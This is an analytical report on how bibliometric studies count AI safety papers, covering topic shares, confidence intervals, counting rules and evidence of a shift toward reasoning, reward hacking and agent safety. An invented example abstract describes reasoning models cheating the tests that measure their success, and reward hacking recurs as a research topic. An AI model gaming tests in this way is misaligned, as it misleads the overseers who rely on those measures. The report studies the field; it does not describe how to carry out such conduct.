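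The definition of safety is a more likely cause. Early research on adversarial examples mostly concerned attacks on image classifiers, and Silva and Oduro leave these attacks out of their safety class. They do count attacks on language models, but those became a major subject only later. Their rules therefore remove much of the early research on attacks while keeping early interpretability research, even on toy models.

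The Tracker also has a separate class for reliability, but its early results suggest that more papers on attacks stayed in its safety class. Reading the early papers' labels would show whether this is true. A small difference would be enough to change which topic is larger. Adding 20 papers on attacks to Silva and Oduro's safety class for 2020, or 0.3% of the papers they collected for that year, would make robustness larger than interpretability.

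The conflict also depends on how each project groups its topics. Silva and Oduro combine interpretability with monitoring, but this makes little difference because monitoring has only 18 papers over six years. It matters more that the Tracker separates adversarial robustness from red-teaming. If it combined them, research on attacks would total 584 papers over eight years, compared with 657 on interpretability, and might have kept its lead for longer.

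Splitting the category further would have the opposite effect. A reader commenting on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* suggested dividing adversarial robustness into several kinds of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Each new category would be smaller than the original, so interpretability could become the largest topic even if no new papers were published.

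The two results also cover different periods, 2020 to 2022 for the Tracker's statement and 2020 alone for the 55.9% figure. Interpretability could have led in 2020 even if adversarial robustness was larger over the three years.

Interpretability declined only as a share of safety papers. The number of interpretability papers rose from 19 in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, and interpretability and understanding rose from 0.3% to 2.1% of all accepted papers.

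### Small early samples

There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so each one changes a topic's share by about three percentage points. Agent foundations, a theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% of safety papers that year to 0.6% in 2025 because the rest of safety research grew so much. The number of agent foundations papers went from six to about eight, although Silva and Oduro write that the topic "almost disappeared".

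A confidence interval shows how uncertain such shares are. The Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of papers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Applying the formula to Silva and Oduro's figures gives these results:

| Topic and year | Papers | Share of safety papers | 95% interval |
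|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding, 2020 | 19 of 34 | 55.9% | 39.5–71.1% |
| Interpretability and understanding, 2025 | About 417 of 1,282 | 32.5% | 30.0–35.1% |
| Agent foundations, 2020 | 6 of 34 | 17.6% | 8.3–33.5% |
| Agent foundations, 2025 | About 8 of 1,282 | 0.6% | 0.3–1.2% |

The two intervals for interpretability don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The size of the fall is much less certain, with a range of about 7 to 39 percentage points by Newcombe's method, a standard way to combine two such intervals.

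Silva and Oduro labelled every accepted paper with a usable abstract, not a random sample, so the interval is calculated as if 2020's safety papers were one possible outcome of a process that could have produced a slightly different set. It doesn't cover labelling errors or disagreements about the definition, which could matter more. If a broader rule added 20 papers on attacks in 2020, interpretability's share that year would drop from 55.9% to 35.2%, close to its share in 2025. The same rule would add papers in 2025 too, so the trend would depend on how many it added in each year.

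Silva and Oduro's chart marks shares as unstable for years with fewer than 50 safety papers. Combining years would make the shares steadier. The data contain 160 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, enough to measure a share near 50% to within about eight percentage points. But a three-year average would hide any change within those years.

### One paper under three counting rules

Many papers fit more than one topic, so a study also needs a rule for counting them. The following abstract is invented:

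> Reasoning models that use tools to repair software sometimes cheat the tests that measure their success. We present a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and detects plans to cheat before the model edits any files.

A paper can cover reward hacking, reasoning and agent safety at once. With single-label counting, someone has to choose one of these topics. Multi-label counting adds one to each topic's count. Fractional counting adds a third to each, so that every paper still counts as one in total.

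A single label can also hide all three topics. In Silva and Oduro's list, the paper would probably count as monitoring, part of the interpretability and understanding group. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the monitoring of chains of thought and of tool use together under "runtime monitoring". A later rise in papers like this one would look like growth in monitoring, or even in interpretability.

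The rule for counting papers that cover several topics can also change a trend. Suppose researchers publish 100 alignment papers in each of two years. In the first year, 40 are about preference learning and 20 are about each of the other three topics, with no overlap. In the second, 40 are again about preference learning, 10 are about each of the other three topics alone, and 30 combine those three topics.

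| Year and counting rule | Preference learning | Reward hacking | Reasoning | Agent safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, any rule | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Second year, single label for the problem studied | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Second year, single label for the system studied | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Second year, multi-label | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Second year, fractional | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

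The count of reward hacking papers doubles under one single-label rule and halves under the other. Multi-label counting doubles the counts for all three topics, while fractional counting leaves them unchanged. Multi-label counting shows how many papers address each topic. Fractional counting comes closer to measuring how research effort is divided among topics, but it assumes that the effort behind each paper is split equally among its topics.

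A topic's share also depends on whether it is calculated from papers or labels. Preference learning accounts for 40% of papers in both years, but under multi-label counting it accounts for only 25% of labels in the second year. A chart of label shares would therefore show a sharp decline in preference learning, even though the number of papers on it hadn't changed.

Fractional counts have a similar weakness because they depend on how many labels are available. If the list also included monitoring, each of the 30 combined papers would contribute a quarter to reward hacking instead of a third, and the reward hacking count would fall from 20 to 17.5.

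In Roytburg and Miller's data, safety's share depends on the rule for counting mixed papers and authors. Of their 6,442 papers, 44.6% are purely about safety and 9.5% are mixed, so safety's share is 44.6% if mixed papers don't count toward it, 54.1% if they count fully and 49.3% if they count as half. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% are mixed, so the share who work on safety ranges from 27% to 78%, depending on the rule.

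Silva and Oduro's model could also give each paper a second subdomain. Their published totals count only the first, but once they release their labels, other researchers could count both and see which topics' totals change most.

### The border between safety and capabilities

Another common problem is deciding whether a paper is about safety at all. A second invented abstract shows how this affects preference learning:

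> We introduce a faster method for preference optimisation. Models trained with it follow instructions better on three benchmarks and give fewer harmful answers.

Better instruction following is a gain in capability, but it also makes a model more likely to do what its users intend. Fewer harmful answers are a gain in safety. The outcome depends on each study's rule:

| Study | Relevant rule | Likely result |
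|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory | Alignment with human intentions counts, but papers that stress benchmark gains are less likely to qualify | Probably not safety |
| Silva and Oduro | Safety must be at least an equal goal | Depends on how the model reads the last few words |
| Toner and Acharya | The system must learn or infer a reward function | Unclear, since some methods have no separate reward model |
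| Delaney and colleagues | Better human feedback counts as safety research | Safety, if one of the three companies published it |

Single-label counting adds one to either safety or capabilities for the paper, multi-label counting adds one to each, and fractional counting adds half to each. The paper would also be more likely to count as safety under ETO's definition if its abstract started with harmful answers and left out the benchmarks, even with the same method and experiments.

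Silva and Oduro labelled 398 safety papers as alignment training, the subdomain where this paper would most likely belong. Moving all of them to capabilities would reduce safety's six-year share of accepted papers from 3.1% to 2.6% and raise interpretability's share of safety papers from 34.9% to 42.7%. This is an extreme case, because some alignment training is clearly about safety. Counting each paper as half would give safety a 2.9% share of accepted papers.

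Errors in the other direction, where the Tracker misses safety papers, could be larger because most accepted papers are outside the safety class. If 1% of the papers the Tracker placed in other classes belonged in safety, there would be about 535 more safety papers, and safety's share of accepted papers for 2019–2026 would rise from 4.2% to 5.1%.

Toner and Acharya had the same difficulty before RLHF became common in chatbots. They concluded that reward learning fit the idea of AI safety less well than robustness or interpretability did, because much of the work on reward learning had other aims.

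What counts as safety research can also change as a method becomes common. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post, uses a proxy count of arXiv papers on RLHF, which rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. It attributes this growth to RLHF becoming standard practice and no longer being a safety topic. The counts alone can't establish that explanation, but they show how many RLHF papers a safety filter could exclude.

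Suppose all 25 RLHF papers in 2021 counted as safety research, but only a tenth of those in 2025 did. A study limited to safety papers would then find about 178 RLHF papers in 2025, a sevenfold increase, while RLHF research as a whole grew 71-fold. If safety research grew more than sevenfold, RLHF's share of it would fall. A study of preference learning should therefore search all AI papers first, then report separately how many have safety as a goal.

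### Checks that a sound study reports

A sound study applies at least two definitions to the same papers. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that another way of dividing the field could change their results, but they don't test one. Silva and Oduro plan to release labels for both safety and reliability, so readers who prefer a broader definition could combine the two. Annual totals for the combined class would show whether safety's growth depends on the narrower definition.

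A second labeller should also check the topic labels, because people who agree on what counts as safety may still disagree on topics. Silva and Oduro's second model agreed with the first on the subdomain group for 85% of 363 papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. That sample combines ethics and safety papers from all six years, so it can't show how reliable the early safety labels are. Two people could independently label all 34 safety papers from 2020 in an afternoon. They would also need to read a sample of reliability papers from that year to find any that a different definition of safety would include.

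A study should use the same categories for every year and publish counts for the smallest categories as well as for any larger groups. Readers could then combine adversarial robustness with red-teaming, or separate monitoring from interpretability, and see whether the trend changes. If a new topic needs its own category, the researchers should relabel papers from earlier years too.

A study that reports a topic's share of papers should also give the number of papers on that topic and the total used to calculate the share. In 2025, interpretability and understanding accounted for about 417 papers, or 32.5% of the 1,282 safety papers and 2.1% of the 20,160 accepted papers. If a paper can have several labels, the study should also state the average number of labels per paper each year, because a rise in that average can make every topic appear to grow.

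## Evidence of a move from preference learning to reasoning, reward hacking and agent safety

The supposed shift combines three claims: AI research as a whole moved toward reasoning and agents, safety research moved with it, and the number of papers on preference learning fell, not just their share. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

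### Preference learning and RLHF

The clearest sign of a decline comes from Hugging Face, a website where AI developers share models and vote for notable new arXiv papers. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,388 papers from the site's daily list, dating from May 2023 to April 2026. Google's Gemini gave each paper two or three topic labels and four to six keywords, then merged each month's labels into about 20 broader topics.

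In mid-2024, about 25% of the papers on reinforcement learning had RLHF as a keyword. By early 2025, about 65% had GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train R1. RLVR also became more common. In papers on large language models, RLHF and DPO declined while chain of thought, GRPO and RLVR rose. Du and colleagues interpret this as a shift from preference-based training to verifiable rewards.

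These percentages are shares of reinforcement learning papers, and reinforcement learning had become the largest topic on the list by mid-2025. RLHF's share could therefore have fallen without any drop in the number of RLHF papers.

GRPO isn't an alternative to RLHF either. It scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The scores can come from an automatic check or from a reward model fitted to human preferences, and DeepSeek used both for R1. Gemini could give only a few keywords per paper, so it could have listed GRPO but not RLHF for a paper that used both. The rise of GRPO therefore shows that researchers adopted a new algorithm, but not where their rewards came from. The rise of RLVR is better evidence of a change in rewards.

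The daily list also favours new subjects. It contains only 2–3% of arXiv papers, and those with the most unusual combinations of topics received about twice as many votes as the most conventional ones. Researchers could still be publishing plenty of papers on RLHF that get few votes.

Conference papers show a different pattern. For *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 104,482 papers published at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They turned titles and abstracts into embeddings, grouped them with HDBSCAN and had ChatGPT name the resulting 324 topics. By 2025, preference alignment, reasoning and long-context modelling each had more than 200 papers a year, after growth that Xue and colleagues call exponential.

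Their data for 2025 are incomplete, however. They have 7,269 papers that year from five conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Silva and Oduro counted 7,033 at ICML and ICLR alone, so the total cannot include the 5,286 from NeurIPS. Authors had submitted to ICLR before R1's release and to ICML within days of it. The 200 papers therefore show that preference learning was still a large topic when reasoning models arrived, but they are weak evidence about what happened afterwards.

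The same gap affects how Xue and colleagues measure recent growth:

annual growth = √(papers in 2025 ÷ papers in 2023) − 1

Their whole collection shrank from 20,944 papers in 2023 to 18,145 in 2025. A topic that kept the same share would appear to shrink by 7% a year, so recent growth in preference alignment may be faster than it looks. Growth since 2020 may be slower than it looks, because the same five conferences have only 264 papers for 2020, although ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted more than 3,600 that year.

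arXiv counts at least include papers that authors wrote after R1. The proxy count of RLHF papers in *A genealogy of AI safety* was far higher in 2025 than in 2021, which rules out a collapse over those four years. The two endpoints can't show whether the number peaked in 2024 and then fell.

For safety research alone, the category nearest to preference learning is alignment training. When Silva and Oduro describe change over time, they combine it with attacks, defences, safeguards and evaluations. Together these areas grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 (six papers) to 60% in 2025 (about 770). Silva and Oduro connect the growth of alignment training to the spread of chatbots. The Tracker's public data files would allow a separate yearly series for alignment training, but distinguishing preference learning from other kinds would require reading the papers.

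RLHF now makes up a smaller share of the reinforcement learning research that attracts attention online, but these figures don't show that researchers now publish fewer papers on preference learning.

### Reasoning

The best before-and-after figures for reasoning come from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026). They studied 80,814 papers from ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2017 and 2025. They used KeyBERT to pick out the phrases closest in meaning to each paper's title and keywords, then merged different spellings of the same term. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

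| Topic label | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2024 to 2025 | Share of papers in 2024 | Share of papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | None | 47 | 216 | 4.6 times | 0.33% | 1.09% |
| Agents | 1 | 12 | 51 | 4.3 times | 0.08% | 0.26% |
| Video generation | 4 | 20 | 84 | 4.2 times | 0.14% | 0.42% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 | 3.7 times | 0.19% | 0.51% |
| All papers | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | 1.4 times | 100% | 100% |

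The share of papers on reasoning more than tripled in a year. Reasoning research also seems to have grown faster than language-model research in general. Papers with a "language model" keyword rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, roughly doubling each year. If that growth was steady, papers on reasoning increased about 2.3 times as fast.

The zero for 2023 understates research on reasoning. A NeurIPS workshop on mathematical reasoning was already in its third edition that year, and Xue and colleagues found that use of GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, had risen sharply since 2023. "Reasoning" appeared as a standalone label in 2024. Some of the increase from 47 to 216 probably reflects wider use of that label, and interest in the subject had started to grow well before o1-preview.

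The paper totals used to calculate the shares are also slightly doubtful. Khanbayov and Kurban report 4,547 main-track papers at ACL in 2025, while Silva and Oduro found 1,698. The larger figure may include papers from Findings, ACL's secondary publication, even though Khanbayov and Kurban say they left those out. Their ACL total is also much higher than Silva and Oduro's for 2024, so the discrepancy affects the level of reasoning's share more than its growth.

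A more serious problem is that the 2025 figure combines papers from before and after R1. Researchers submitting to NeurIPS had almost four months to respond to R1, but the conference supplied only 27% of that year's papers. Reasoning models are a plausible cause if most of the 216 reasoning papers appeared there. But if ICLR 2025 already had its full share of the increase, the growth began too early for R1 to explain it. Khanbayov and Kurban have released each paper's labels, conference and year, so anyone can check.

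Du and colleagues' list dates the change more precisely. Large language models and diffusion models, which generate images and video, were its leading topics in early 2025, but reinforcement learning overtook them by mid-year. They attribute this to the use of GRPO and RLVR for reasoning, which fits the release of R1 in January.

*The Pulse of AI Research*, an online analysis of 105,983 arXiv papers from four categories, covers January 2025 to March 2026. It can show how topics changed during that period, but it has no papers from before reasoning models for comparison. It also uses non-negative matrix factorisation to sort the papers into 20 topics, with an average of about 5,300 papers each. These topics are too broad to isolate reward hacking or agent safety.

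### Agent safety

Research on agents has grown quickly, though the rate depends on the label. Khanbayov and Kurban tracked four overlapping labels from 2024 to 2025. "Agent" grew 4.3 times, "multi-agent system" 4.7 times, "agents" 8.3 times and "LLM agents" 11 times. Together they covered more than 150 papers in 2025, or about 0.8% of the total. Du and colleagues also place agents near their highest share so far.

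Most research on agents isn't about safety. Only two of the 23 NeurIPS 2026 workshops with agents in their titles also had a safety theme. The number of papers on agents could therefore rise steeply while the number on agent safety stayed the same.

No category in the safety studies matches agent safety well. The Tracker's categories for multi-agent safety and monitoring together contain only 4% of its safety papers. Work on attacks against a single agent would usually go under red-teaming or adversarial robustness. The growth in benchmarks that Li and colleagues documented is more direct evidence, but it comes from only one kind of paper.

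A rough calculation from Silva and Oduro's shares gives three safety papers in 2020 and about 90 in 2025 for the neighbouring topics of scalable oversight, multi-agent safety and governance combined. Their share of all safety papers fell from 9% to 7%, but with only three papers in 2020, the change could easily be chance.

*A genealogy of AI safety* describes a broader change, from early work on strategy and agent foundations toward interpretability, evaluations and control. Its author compiled a timeline of notable events and warns that the number listed for each year depends on how many they collected. A research direction with no recent event on the timeline may still be active on arXiv.

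The evidence that safety research followed the rest of AI toward agents is mostly indirect. Safety makes up a growing share of conference papers, but that growth could have come from interpretability or attacks on ordinary chatbots.

### Reward hacking

None of the whole-field or conference studies gives a separate figure for reward hacking, and their methods make it easy to miss. Xue and colleagues required at least 50 papers to form a topic, and Du and colleagues merged each month's labels into about 20, so papers on a small subject can be counted under reinforcement learning, language models or alignment training.

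The argument that reward hacking research has grown relies on collections of examples, new terms such as "tool-call hacking", and the additional cases that reasoning models gave researchers to study. These are good reasons to expect growth, but they don't measure it.

A count would also need enough papers to distinguish growth from chance. Suppose a conference accepts the same number of papers two years running, and the number on reward hacking rises from 10 to 20. A 95% interval for the ratio of the second year to the first runs from 0.9 to 4.3, which just includes 1, or no growth. If the number rises from 40 to 80 instead, the interval is 1.4 to 2.9. Combining several conferences with similar deadlines would help, as would monthly arXiv counts.

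### A before-and-after test

Comparing a topic before and after late 2024 isn't enough, because many topics were growing anyway. A better test also follows a comparison topic that reasoning models are unlikely to have affected:

relative growth = (topic after ÷ topic before) ÷ (comparison after ÷ comparison before)

A result of 1 means both topics grew at the same rate. If both topics come from the same set of papers, the total number of papers cancels out of the formula, so uncertainty about that total doesn't affect the result.

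An earlier period is also needed to check whether the topic was already growing faster. The next table uses invented numbers for ICLR. Papers for ICLR 2025 were due before R1's release, and papers for ICLR 2026 were due eight months after it.

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Federated learning | 50 | 75 | 110 |
| Relative growth since the previous year | Not applicable | 1.3 | 2.7 |

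Before reasoning models appeared, research on reward hacking was growing 1.3 times as fast as research on federated learning, a method of training models on data that stay on separate devices. Afterward, it grew 2.7 times as fast as federated learning, about twice what its earlier trend would predict.

Reinforcement learning may be a poor baseline for this test. Khanbayov and Kurban contrast it with topics that surged, because it grew smoothly from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. That is 8.7-fold growth, close to the 8.1-fold growth for all papers. However, they also report that its growth accelerated in 2024 and 2025, possibly because of RLHF and research on reasoning. If so, using it as the baseline would subtract part of the effect that the test is meant to find.

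Federated learning is a better comparison topic. Its highest annual count between 2023 and 2025 was 2.5 times its 2022 count, while the total number of papers had grown 2.3-fold by 2025. It also has a distinctive name and little to do with chains of thought. But if researchers left federated learning to work on reasoning, its count would fall and reasoning's relative growth would look larger. Using several comparison topics reduces that risk.

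Khanbayov and Kurban's figures show how much the choice can matter. The table compares the growth of reasoning and agents from 2024 to 2025 with five possible baselines:

| Baseline | Its own growth | Relative growth of reasoning (95% interval) | Relative growth of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.4 times | 3.3 (2.4–4.6) | 3.1 |
| Diffusion models | 1.2 times | 3.7 (2.7–5.1) | 3.4 |
| Scaling laws | 3.3 times | 1.4 (0.8–2.5) | 1.3 |
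| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 times | 1.2 (0.7–2.1) | 1.1 |
| Video generation | 4.2 times | 1.1 (0.6–2.0) | 1.0 |

Reasoning grew much faster than AI research in general, but any difference between its growth and that of video generation could be due to chance. The comparison is deliberately strict, because Khanbayov and Kurban had listed the last three baselines for their fast growth. Still, a small, new label can quadruple in a year for reasons unrelated to reasoning models. Diffusion models are a much larger topic that combines several labels, and large topics rarely grow that fast.

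Repeating the test with ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2026 would avoid mixing papers from before and after R1. The test would also be worth running for preference learning. Relative growth below 1 would mean that the topic had fallen behind, and a lower count in 2026 would mean that it had shrunk.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Some of the apparent shift could come from the growth of the field. Khanbayov and Kurban built an early-warning test for topics about to surge, which they defined as at least tripling the 2022 paper count by 2025. This measure depends on the field's growth, although they believe that using a multiple avoids this. The total number of papers grew 2.3 times over that period, so a topic could triple its count while its share of all papers rose by only about 30%.

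Their test flags a label if it is new, growing quickly, present at three or more conferences and still fairly small. They set the thresholds using data up to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics in 2022. The test flagged 71 topics, of which 19 later tripled (27% precision). Those 19 were among 30 topics that tripled in all (63% recall). In 2025 it flagged 126 topics, including reasoning and agents. If precision stayed the same, only about 34 of those would triple, so a flag is a reason to keep watching a topic but isn't evidence that its growth will last.

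Renaming is harder to rule out, and it could affect the rising topics as well as RLHF. Researchers who once wrote about "multi-step question answering" may now write about "reasoning". Khanbayov and Kurban expect work on agents to settle on a few standard terms before it surges. If so, part of the surge in any one term will come from papers that would previously have used a different one.

New products could also have caused the shift. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so university researchers could study a strong reasoning model on their own computers. The growth in papers would then be real, but it would reflect which models were available rather than a change in researchers' views of which problems matter. If so, the number of papers should have risen more after R1's release in January 2025 than after o1-preview's in September 2024, and the papers should concentrate heavily on models with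 public weights. Xue and colleagues used a language model to extract model architectures and training methods from the full text of papers, and a similar approach could record which models each paper studies.

Funding is another possible explanation for the growth. The Tracker found acknowledgements of Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, in 120 safety papers, about 5% of those whose full text it could check. The next most common philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with eight. Direct grants from these funders therefore can't account for most of the growth, though the funders may have influenced it by paying for training programmes. Government grants and company budgets could matter more, but the Tracker may miss them because its list concentrates on organisations and funders dedicated to safety.

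A funder's effect on research topics would appear with a delay. If a funder called for proposals on agent safety in early 2025, the resulting papers might reach conferences in 2026. Comparing the topics of funded and unfunded papers in both years would show whether the funder had changed the direction of the field or supported a change already under way.

### Who writes safety papers

Topics can change because existing researchers switch or because new people arrive. The Tracker's data on organisations partly show which happened. Its developers searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then used a language model to verify the matches.

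| | 2019 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a listed organisation or funder | 5 | 150 | 30 times |
| No link found | 4 | 804 | 201 times |
| Safety papers checked | 9 | 954 | 106 times |
| Linked share | 56% | 16% | |

Papers with no link account for 85% of the increase. The 2019 share is based on nine papers and has a 95% interval of 27% to 81%, but even its lower end is well above the 2026 share of 16%. The Tracker's developers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but including those would raise the 2026 share to only about 17%.

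Most of the growth in safety papers at these conferences has therefore come from outside the organisations most closely associated with the field. That makes it unlikely that a fixed group of safety researchers simply moved from one topic to the next. The listed organisations also published more, so there is no sign that outsiders replaced them.

The Tracker's method of crediting papers affects which organisations seem most important. Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had an author on 107. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, led the most papers, at 48. The Tracker credits a paper to such a programme even when the programme is mentioned only in the acknowledgements.

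A link to an organisation is also a poor measure of experience, since a newcomer writing a first safety paper at MATS has one, while a university professor who has studied alignment for ten years may not. The Tracker's published totals don't divide these papers by topic, so they can't show whether newcomers prefer agent safety to preference learning.

Following individual authors would show more directly whether researchers have moved from preference learning to agent safety. Suppose 1,000 people publish on agent safety in 2026. If, between 2022 and 2024, 150 of them had published on preference learning, 600 had published only on other AI topics and 250 had published nothing, at most 15% could have switched from preference learning. Some of the 150 may still be working on it, and only the switch by those who stopped would reduce the number of preference learning papers.

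New authors' motives could affect how long a topic stays popular. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* says that most safety papers serve academic careers more than they reduce the risk of catastrophe. If that is right, once another subject becomes easier to publish on, researchers may leave reward hacking as quickly as they took it up. But this is one newcomer's impression from assembling a database, and nobody has measured the authors' motives.

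### What citations add

A count of papers gives an influential paper the same weight as one that nobody reads. Citations can distinguish them, and sometimes change the rankings. ETO found that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most AI safety articles. When it counted only highly cited articles, Carnegie Mellon moved into first place, and Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences entered the top ten.

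Citations could help distinguish a loss of interest in preference learning from a change in how researchers use it. If fewer people publish new RLHF methods but papers on reasoning models keep citing the old ones, RLHF has become a standard tool. If citations fall as well, researchers have probably turned to something else.

Citations arrive too slowly to show yet whether research has moved from preference learning to reasoning, reward hacking and agent safety. A paper gets its first citation only after someone has done new research and published it. A team that responded to a February 2025 preprint might have submitted to ICLR in September 2025 and presented the result in 2026. Databases then take time to record the citation. Most work on reward hacking in reasoning models has had little more than a year to collect citations, far less than the 2022 papers on preference learning.

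Xue and colleagues combine citations and papers in a score for each topic:

impact = (0.6 × citations + 0.4 × papers) ÷ the highest such total for any topic

A topic with 200 papers and 5,000 citations gets 3,000 points from citations and 80 from papers, before the division. Because the formula doesn't put the two figures on the same scale first, the score ranks topics almost entirely by citations. It therefore favours older topics, even though it is meant to help identify promising new ones.

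Votes on Hugging Face are available within days, but they measure attention rather than use. They can also make interest look shorter-lived than it is. Du and colleagues found that the typical topic lost half its share within a month of its peak. But they included topics with as few as 15 papers in three years, so a "peak" might be a month with three papers, and a drop to one paper the next month would count as a collapse.

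Using citations to find papers can also bias which ones enter a database. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers and then considered only papers that cited at least three of them. A paper on agent security that drew mainly on computer security research could be excluded. Citations may also go to a different version of the same work. One reader commented that arXiv copies of papers from Transformer Circuits, a website for interpretability research, had almost no citations, presumably because people cite the website.

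Comparing papers at the same age removes much of the advantage of older work. Researchers could count the citations each paper receives in its first two years, then divide by the average for all AI papers posted in the same month. Dividing by the average adjusts for the growing number of papers that can cite others. The five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied published 38% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. A full comparison of papers from the first halves of 2024 and 2025 won't be possible until mid-2027.
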